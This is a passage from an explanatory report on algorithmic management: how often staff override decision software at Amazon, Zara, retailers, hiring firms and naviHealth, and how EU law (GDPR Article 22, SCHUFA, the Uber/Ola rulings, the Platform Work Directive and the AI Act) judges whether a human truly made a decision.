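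Amazon has since introduced AI for the people who run its warehouses. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Project Eluna as an AI model that helps operators make better-informed decisions. Such tools may have mixed results. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that a new AI scheduling system was unsuccessful and caused trouble with managers. Markus and Pfeffer would expect managers to resist a system that took decisions away from them, but bad schedules would also annoy them.

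### The French decision

In November 2019 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, inspected the offices of Amazon France Logistique and two of its warehouses. On 27 December 2023 it fined the company €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* describes the three indicators in dispute:

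- The "stow machine gun" flagged workers who scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting them into storage.
- "Idle time" recorded any period of more than ten minutes in which a worker on a direct task did not use the scanner.
- "Latency time" covered scanner inactivity just before and after scheduled breaks.

The CNIL held that these indicators intruded too far on workers' privacy and their right to safe working conditions. It was concerned that such precise measurement could make workers justify even brief interruptions. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the quality and productivity indicators for 31 days. Amazon responded that it would switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to 30, according to SecurityWeek.

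Amazon also appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful. The court reasoned that the 1.25-second signal existed to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed. It considered ten minutes long enough to avoid flagging ordinary short pauses. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) summarises the ruling as finding that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required. But the court found that Amazon had not justified keeping every indicator for 31 days. It cut the fine to €15 million, part of which was for breaches Amazon did not contest, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policies.

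The case was about privacy, and a separate GDPR rule covers decisions that software makes alone. Still, the limit on storage affects how well people can check the system. A worker who wants to challenge a warning three weeks later may need the original scans, and so may a manager who is considering an override. If Amazon kept only weekly averages, both would have to accept them without being able to check them, which is another example of uncertainty absorption. The ruling leaves some room for keeping detailed records, because the court objected to Amazon keeping every indicator for the same long period without showing why each was necessary.

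### How common such software is

Amazon's use of software to manage workers is extreme, but the practice is common. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It asked mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries which of 15 kinds of tool their firms used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

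| Share of firms using | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The American figures are so uniform that part of the gap may come from how managers answered. More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools. The definition is also very broad, since a firm counts if it uses software to allocate shifts, with or without AI. Across all the countries, 14% of firms used tools that penalise poor performance, the closest match to Amazon's warnings, while 23% used tools that reward good performance. The penalising tools were less common in every country.

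Surveys of workers give lower numbers. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Their report, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, found that employers digitally monitored the working hours of 37% of workers and that software allocated the working time of 24%. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) adds that software assigned tasks to 21% of workers, and to 40% in Poland. Automatic evaluation was rarer.

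Survey estimates of algorithmic management vary widely depending on the question asked. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites one survey that puts its use at 51.3% and another that puts it at 14.5% of firms, and advises caution with all such estimates. We can be fairly confident that software schedules a large minority of European workers, but much less confident about how many it disciplines.

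In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use these tools said the tools improved their decisions, and they credited better information, more speed and more autonomy. This is the best evidence that algorithmic management doesn't simply take control away from managers, though they were judging their own decisions. American managers commonly thought the tools reduce bias, while those in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

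Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools also had at least one concern. Unclear accountability for wrong decisions worried 28%, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. A manager can make faster and better-informed decisions on most days and still not know whom to ask when a recommendation looks wrong.

How workers fare varies greatly with the kind of software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant harm associated with the mix of computer monitoring and automatic evaluation common in offices. About 7% of EU workers, many of them in transport and logistics, had both software directing their work and digital tracking of their physical location. This combination was associated with more stress and less autonomy. The survey cannot show that the software caused either, since warehouse and transport jobs may already have been more stressful and more closely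 supervised.

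## Prices, hiring and nursing-home stays: staff who may overrule the software

By the lawyer's account, managers at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse had only a narrow right to stop a dismissal. Many firms give employees a much broader right to reject, for any reason, the price their software recommends or its ranking of job applicants. Such software is called a decision support system, and an employee who rejects or changes its recommendation overrides it.

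Even staff with such a broad right to overrule the software may rarely use it, either because they trust the software or because overriding it gets them into trouble. They may also use it too often and cost the firm money. Field studies of retailers and employers have found both good and bad overrides.

### Clearance prices at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines how managers at the fashion retailer Zara used pricing software. Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. In each country, one manager sets the prices with help from a small committee and can cut them again every week. In the winter of 2010, a manager had hundreds of prices to set each week.

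Before the software, Zara's managers worked from weekly reports on stock and sales, which showed how many weeks the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale. If it would outlast the clearance period, managers usually cut the price. They also liked to bring products together at one price. Zara's rules didn't let those products be priced separately again, so each time managers did this, they had one fewer price to set.

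This method is good at clearing stock, but clearing stock can bring in less money. In an invented example, a shop has 100 coats left and can sell 70 of them at €50 or all of them at €30. It would take in €3,500 at the higher price, with 30 coats left unsold, and €3,000 at the lower price.

Zara's system forecasts demand and searches for the prices that will bring in the most revenue. In a trial in two countries in 2008, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it gradually elsewhere and left the final pricing decision to the country managers. Their pay rose with the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

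Managers often didn't follow the software's price recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had data on seven Zara sales from 2010 to 2013, covering 20 groups of women's clothing in 56 countries at first and 84 by the end. In 34 of the first 56 countries, Zara owned the stores, and managers had to use the system but could override it. In the other 22, franchise companies ran the stores and could ignore the system.

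| Winter 2010 sale | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Manager set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Manager set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

In a common disagreement, the software recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. The software's median recommended cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

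Managers seem to have kept using their old method. In the countries where Zara owned the stores, they overrode 39% of recommendations on average. The chance of an override rose by 0.9 percentage points for each extra week the stock would last, and by 2.6 points for each extra price to set within a product group. When managers overrode the software, they tended to set fewer separate prices than it had recommended.

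Franchise managers also cut prices to clear stock, but a heavier workload made them slightly less likely to override the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest this was because they worked apart from one another. The managers for Zara's own stores all set prices at headquarters in Spain, where they may have felt they had to prove themselves in front of colleagues by overriding recommendations. But the evidence on franchise workloads is fairly weak.

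### Two changes to the screen

Zara had modelled the new system's screen on the old reports, so stock and speed of sales were still the most prominent figures. In the summer of 2011, it added the figure that the software was designed to maximise, a score from 0 to 100 comparing revenue from the sale with what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. The score made no clear difference to how often managers followed the software. Managers may not have known whether a particular score, such as 43, was good.

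In the summer of 2012, Zara began showing managers their score from the same week of the previous year beside their current one. The rate at which franchise managers followed the pricing software then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own stores. The change left managers as free as before to overrule the software and did not alter how it calculated prices.

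Zara made the changes everywhere at once, so there was no proper control group. The researchers used the own-store managers for comparison, even though those managers had asked for the changes and may have responded to them too. If they did, the true effect was larger than 9.5 points.

The franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this convergence is probably chance, because a manager with an unusually low figure one season tends to be closer to average the next, but that doesn't explain why average adherence rose.

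Revenue scores were higher in the winter of 2013 than in the winter of 2010, but the extra adherence may not be the reason, because a lot else can change at a fashion retailer in three years. The 2008 trial is better evidence that the recommendations were worth following, though it covered only two countries.

It is also hard to tell how much control the software had. The researchers could see when a manager confirmed the recommended price, but not whether the manager had already planned to charge it. The software therefore probably determined fewer prices than the 61% in the table. The same problem affects any attempt to measure real authority by counting overrides, as Aghion and Tirole suggested.

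### Car parts: two experiments with opposite results

A car-parts retailer measured the value of overrides more directly in an experiment, which Kesavan and Kushwaha describe in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and the merchants who managed the product ranges could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchant in the other 85%, so that the same product could be compared under both decisions.

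On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones.

A likely reason is that such software learns from past sales, and newer products have few. A merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which it needs a certain part. For an old part, the sales records already reflect most of what the merchant knows, and the merchant may be stocking it out of habit.

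Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report a second experiment, at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the sales forecast for some products before an inventory algorithm used it, while the algorithm handled the other products without them. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average, the opposite of the first experiment's result.

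The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, usually by modest amounts. By comparison, Zara's store managers overrode about 40% of recommendations and probably lost revenue by doing so. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that staff are too stubborn.

Most of the merchants' changes made little difference to profit. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin. The top tenth accounted for two-thirds of the net gain. The top three-tenths accounted for slightly more than all of it, because changes to some less valuable products lost money. Merchants again did especially well with growing products, where they cut the average squared error of the forecasts by more than half, but they barely changed it for established products.

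The study's appendix also shows how a merchant who knows something useful can still make a forecast worse. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance (a measure of how widely the errors scatter) is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The second term is the noise that the merchant adds. The third is negative if the merchant tends to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. The scatter shrinks only if this correction outweighs the noise, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½var(η).

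Suppose, in an invented example, that the algorithm's forecast is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, equally often, and that the merchant moves every forecast by 10. The error disappears if the merchant picks the right direction, but otherwise it doubles and its square quadruples. The merchant must therefore be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error. If the merchant moves forecasts by only 5 units, the threshold falls to 62.5%. A merchant who is right 70% of the time therefore reduces the average squared error with 5-unit changes but increases it with 10-unit changes.

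The merchants in the experiment passed this test easily. Their changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130.

One experiment may have found a loss and the other a gain because the merchants could change different steps. In the first experiment, they overruled the software's decision about whether a store should keep a product. In the second, they corrected one input, expected sales, and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm. A merchant who knows that demand for a part will rise doesn't necessarily know how many stores should stock it. This explanation is a guess, because the software and the choice of products also differed.

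*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from another large retailer, supports the more cautious conclusion that overrides help only in some conditions. Managers' overrides improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain. Their overrides did harm when other people pressured them or when their incentives conflicted with the firm's.

### Managers who hire against a test

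The car-parts retailer could compare stores chosen at random. Most employers can't or won't do that, so researchers have to judge overrides by what happened afterwards. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) did this in *Discretion in Hiring* for 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and had introduced a job test.

The test put each applicant in a top, middle or bottom group. The firms encouraged managers to consider the results but left the choice to them, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. People hired after a location began using the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

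Managers still made exceptions, hiring someone from a lower group ahead of someone from a higher one. The researchers couldn't see why. A manager might have noticed at the interview that the applicant was unusually keen, or might have preferred applicants with a background like their own. A single exception couldn't show the reason, so the researchers compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few.

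Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to go against the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. If managers made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those who made more of them should have hired workers who were at least as good. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more.

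The "not only" is important. Suppose that two managers each hire ten people from similar applicants. People in the top group stay for 12 months on average and people in the middle group for 10. The first manager makes no exceptions, and her ten hires stay for an average of 12 months. The second manager takes four people from the middle group:

| How the second manager picks the four | Average stay of all ten |
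| --- | --- |
| At random | 11.2 months |
| He can spot people who will stay 11 months | 11.6 months |
| He can spot people who will stay 15 months | 13.2 months |

In the middle row, the manager knows something the test doesn't capture, since the four he picks stay longer than others in their group. He would still have done better to follow the test. The study can rule out the bottom row as the typical case, but it can't easily distinguish the other two. The firm's next step depends on which one applies, because a manager who picks at random should stop, while one who knows something could pass it on for somebody to weigh together with the score.

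The comparison has other limits. It mainly measured how long hires stayed, and a manager may reasonably choose someone who will leave sooner but do the job better. Managers may have made some exceptions only because the best applicant took another job. A location where that often happens may also have trouble keeping the people it hires, which would make its manager look like a bad judge of applicants. Comparing similar groups of applicants reduces this problem, but nobody assigned the exceptions at random.

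The result also concerns managers who made more exceptions than others, so it doesn't show that a firm should ban exceptions. The few that a cautious manager makes might be good ones. The case for fewer exceptions is strong for jobs like these, where firms hire many people and turnover is expensive, but weaker for a post that a firm fills once in ten years, because there are few past hires on which to base a test.

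### naviHealth's forecasts

Staff at all of these firms could ignore the software with little personal risk, but staff at naviHealth reportedly could not. This subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the American health insurer, manages the care patients receive after leaving hospital. Many of them have Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the government's insurance for older people. A program called nH Predict forecasts how long each patient will need care. UnitedHealth says it started using the program in July 2019, and that naviHealth uses it for stays in skilled nursing facilities, which are nursing homes that provide medical care and rehabilitation.

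The health news outlet STAT exposed the program's role in November 2023 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). STAT reported that naviHealth had set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and had tightened it to 1% in 2023. Plaintiffs who later sued the company allege that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecasts.

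A target of 1% leaves almost no room for judgement. On a forecast of 20 days, it comes to less than five hours. The target is only slightly more reasonable if it applies to all of an employee's patients together. A care coordinator who has 50 patients with forecasts of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total, would be allowed ten extra days. If one patient needs another two weeks, the coordinator misses the target unless other patients leave early. Under the 3% target, the coordinator could have let two such patients stay.

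UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the group that includes naviHealth, told the healthcare trade publication Becker's that the company uses the program "as a guide" to inform providers and families about what care a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

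The company's reply and the reported targets could both be accurate. Its doctors may well have kept the formal authority to decide, while the targets applied to work done before a case reached them. If coordinators had to keep stays close to the forecast, they had a reason to look for signs that a patient was ready to leave by then and to put them in the file. A doctor who read that file could sincerely make an independent decision and still choose the program's date most of the time.

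It is harder to show that the program led UnitedHealth to refuse more care. In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites the investigation as confirming that the rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

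These figures are only a loose measure of what nH Predict did, although the timing is suspicious. They include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and UnitedHealth has given the court a sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use the program for either. Refusing to pay for a nursing home at all is also a different decision from ending a stay on day 17. And 2020, the first year of the pandemic, is an odd year to start from. Much better evidence would come from comparing how long similar patients stayed before and after the program arrived, or before and after the target went from 3% to 1%.

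### The Lokken lawsuit

Such evidence may come out in court. The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, in a case named after one of the patients, Gene Lokken. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

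Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, explains that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Posts about the lawsuit often misreport this as a 90% error rate for the AI. The share of all denials that were wrong could be far lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It could also be substantial, because a sick person may not have the energy to appeal a wrong decision. Appeals are another kind of override, and they were expensive for these patients.

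*UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reported that the judge let part of the case go ahead on 13 February 2025. Federal law blocked several of the state-law claims, which left claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. The judge saw the question as whether the company had kept to that statement when it allegedly used AI.

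UnitedHealth then asked to start with only the question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of its medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused. The scope matters because a doctor's signature on each denial would largely answer that narrow question without showing whether the doctor could have refused to sign without serious consequences.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, according to Becker’s, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They include:

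- records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and the medical directors who made recommendations, going back to November 2017
- documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions
- the savings on care after hospital that the company expected from buying naviHealth
- the work of an internal AI Review Board that oversaw the program.

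The magistrate judge did not make the company hand over the program's data, rules or source code. The code could show why nH Predict forecast 17 days for a patient, but the personnel records are probably more useful for finding out who was in control, because they could show what happened to a coordinator who recommended 25.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class of members, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In the summer of 2026, the two sides were also arguing over whether part of the class's premiums could count as damages. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for the insurance they got. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which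 generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs object that UnitedHealth should have raised this defence much earlier.

### The price of overruling

A right to override matters only if using it doesn't burden the employee too much. Suppose a coordinator gets satisfaction worth 1 from correcting a wrong recommendation, and any override brings a burden of c in time, awkward questions or a missed target. If the coordinator thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability p, overriding is worthwhile when p is greater than c. If c is 0.1, the coordinator overrides when p is above 10%. If c is 0.9, p must be above 90%. If c is above 1, the coordinator never overrides, even though the job description still allows it.

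Whoever sets c therefore has a good deal of real authority, even without changing the software or giving an order about any particular patient. At naviHealth, if STAT's account is right, this was the manager who chose the 1% target, which turned the program's forecasts into something close to instructions.

The cost of overriding shouldn't always be low. If a mistaken override does as much harm as a mistaken recommendation, an employee should override only when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right, which in this simple model means a cost of 0.5. The managers who hired against the test most often, and the merchants who kept stocking declining products in stores, behaved as if overriding were too easy. Their firms would probably have gained from making it a little harder, for example by asking for a written reason.

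The balance changes when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that sending a frail patient home too early does four times as much harm as paying for a stay that is no longer needed. A coordinator should then override a forecast that seems too short even if there is only a 20% chance that it is wrong, but a tight target discourages this. The insurer pays for extra days in the nursing home, while the patient bears most of the harm of leaving too soon, so an insurer that looks only at its own costs will penalize overrides too heavily. Zara had no such conflict with its country managers, since both did better when revenue rose.

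Firms can also discourage bad overrides without discouraging all of them. A target for staying close to a forecast penalizes good and bad overrides equally. Pay that depends on revenue, as at Zara, penalizes only the bad ones, although Zara's experience suggests that this isn't enough if people misjudge which are which. The comparison with last year's score helped because it gave managers a better idea of how they were doing. The car-parts experiments also suggest leaving merchants free to overrule the software on growing products and making it harder on declining ones.

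Some of the effort of overruling software comes from how a firm arranges the work, as with the rota that supervisors could change only by giving written reasons. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price the vast majority of products and managers monitor the prices and can override them. If managers there had to enter each price by hand, overriding the algorithm would take hardly any more work than agreeing with it, and they would probably override it much more often.

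## The law on when a recommendation counts as a decision

UnitedHealth argues in its defence that nH Predict only guides the people who make the decisions. In the European Union, a firm that can prove this about its software is not subject to one of the main legal limits on automated decisions. Regulators and courts therefore have to judge whether the person who signed off on a decision actually made it.

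### Article 22 and the signature at the end

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. The EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions for it to apply in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly serious effects on the person. The court reads the article as a ban, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

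The ban does not apply if the software's decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about how the software reached it.

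Article 22 of the GDPR has a loophole because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose software picks 40 employees for dismissal and a personnel manager clicks "approve" 40 times in ten minutes. If those clicks make the dismissals human decisions, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the employees may also lose their right to an explanation.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that guidelines from European data protection authorities require more than a symbolic human role, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A personnel manager usually has both on paper, but it is harder to establish whether the manager used them.

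Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to Zara's clearance prices or to the supplier contract that a manager renews after reading a two-page summary.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

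The regional data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA didn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be the decision.

The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score could itself count as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes calculating a probability. The calculation was plainly automated. The effect on OQ was serious enough because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Producing such a score is therefore illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. The case then went back to the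 Wiesbaden court, which had already expressed serious doubts that German law provided a valid exception.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority, but the court looked for real authority. It was enough that a low score nearly always led the bank to refuse the loan, and the court didn't need to show that anyone there had been careless.

The Court of Justice relied on how often a low score leads to refusal, which can differ greatly from how often the score and the final answer agree overall. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people apply to a bank and 200 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 190 of those 200. It also refuses 300 of the 800 people with good scores, because of their income or other debts. The bank's answer agrees with the score in only 690 of the 1,000 cases, which suggests room for human judgement, yet an applicant with a low score has a 95%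 chance of refusal. A firm that reports only how often its staff agree with the software overall can therefore hide a group of people for whom the software determines nearly every outcome.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about what lenders do. This makes the test hard to apply elsewhere. The court didn't say whether 80% would be enough, and a high figure can mislead. A loan officer might check every low-scoring applicant carefully and refuse nearly all of them because they have unpaid debts. The score would then seem to decide cases that the officer had decided independently.

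It is also unclear how far the ruling reaches inside a single firm. The court was worried about a three-party case, in which the party that could explain the score was not the one that refused the loan. An employer that buys a hiring test from a vendor is in much the same position as the bank. But the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study often hired against the test, so its scores may not have been decisive enough to count as decisions. An employer that builds its own software can't claim somebody else has the explanation, so the argument from the gap is weaker there. The naviHealth target would be an easier case if it applied in Europe, because it is hard to see how staff who must keep within 1% of a forecast could avoid drawing strongly on it.

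### Uber and Ola: when the reviewer is a formality

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different approach to the loophole and examined what the human reviewers had done. It did so in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how software compared drivers' behaviour with dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then reviewed the case, and they had internal instructions to consider facts besides the software's output. The messages to three of the drivers gave no details of what they had supposedly done.

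Uber won in the lower court. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and the judges accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. How much the second reviewer adds depends on how independent the two reviews are. If each reviewer independently catches half of the software's mistakes, together they catch three-quarters. If both read the same file and trust the same fraud signal, the second reviewer may add nothing.

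The appeal court wanted evidence that the reviews made a difference. Uber said that staff in Krakow had investigated each case by hand, but it gave no examples or figures for cases in which they had contacted a driver after the first warning and based their decision on that conversation (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had therefore broken Article 22 in three of the four cases.

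The fourth driver lost, because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

It makes sense to look for an interview, because a driver can supply facts the fraud software may lack, such as a closed road that forced a long detour. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, an interview gives the reviewer a chance of learning what happened without relying on the system. But a reviewer may interview a driver and ignore the answers, and one who never calls the driver may still check maps and payment records thoroughly. Uber lost because of the evidence it offered, so a company with the same process but better records of rejected fraud signals might have won.

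The other judgments concerned requests for information. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers asked for their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and for how the company allocated rides. Across the three judgments, the court found that assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for fraud involved automated decisions. Both companies argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that this couldn't justify withholding everything. Metikoš reports that the court required the companies to disclose the factors the software considered and their weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision.

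In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*).

Metikoš calls the rulings only a partial victory, because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Under this reading, a company owes the driver an explanation of the algorithm if its human reviewer is a sham, but not if the reviewer is genuine, even if the algorithm supplied most of the case against the driver. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was only partly automated.

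Regulators have since imposed much larger penalties. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud, and for suspending or permanently removing them over low customer ratings. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions, so it didn't have to judge the quality of any human review.

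Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and plans to appeal the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short, and that it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even so, the fine is a warning to firms that human review before a permanent removal may not excuse an earlier automatic suspension, during which a driver loses income even if later cleared.

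### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with the loophole more directly. It applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance. Workers can also contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them, and those who ask for a review must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. The right to an explanation covers decisions that software "supported" as well as those it made, so a company can't avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision.

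The directive also requires platforms to employ enough reviewers, with the competence, training and authority to overrule the software. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline reviewers for doing this job. That rule addresses the kind of threat naviHealth's staff reportedly faced.

But a directive needs national laws before most people can rely on it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports from a survey by the news site EUobserver that only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only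 four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws.

Drivers in the other 23 countries can still rely on the GDPR, but they may have to show that a reviewer's role was symbolic before they get an explanation.

### The AI Act's duties on oversight

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) matters more to most people, because they don't work through an app. It treats many systems used in employment as "high-risk", including those that screen job applicants, inform promotions and dismissals, allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour, or monitor their performance.

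Companies that develop such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

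Employers that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers before putting such a system into use at work. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an employer bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output. Unlike the protection in Article 22, this right applies whether or not the software decided alone.

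The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for employment systems on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation meant to simplify the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The Act is limited in two ways. First, it exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. This exemption resembles the argument that SCHUFA made and lost. Second, the Act expects overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may do little to prevent it. For some uses of biometric identification, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately, but it has no such rule for dismissals.

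### Proposals for other workplaces

In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would cover all workers, not only those who work through an app. Parliament wanted humans to make the final decisions on matters such as hiring, dismissal and pay. Its resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which has the sole right to propose most EU laws. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* lists guidance on algorithmic management alongside the Platform Work Directive, but employers can ignore guidance more easily than a law.

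In November 2025, the Commission also proposed amending Article 22 to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would widen the contract exception, so fewer firms would need a human reviewer to comply.

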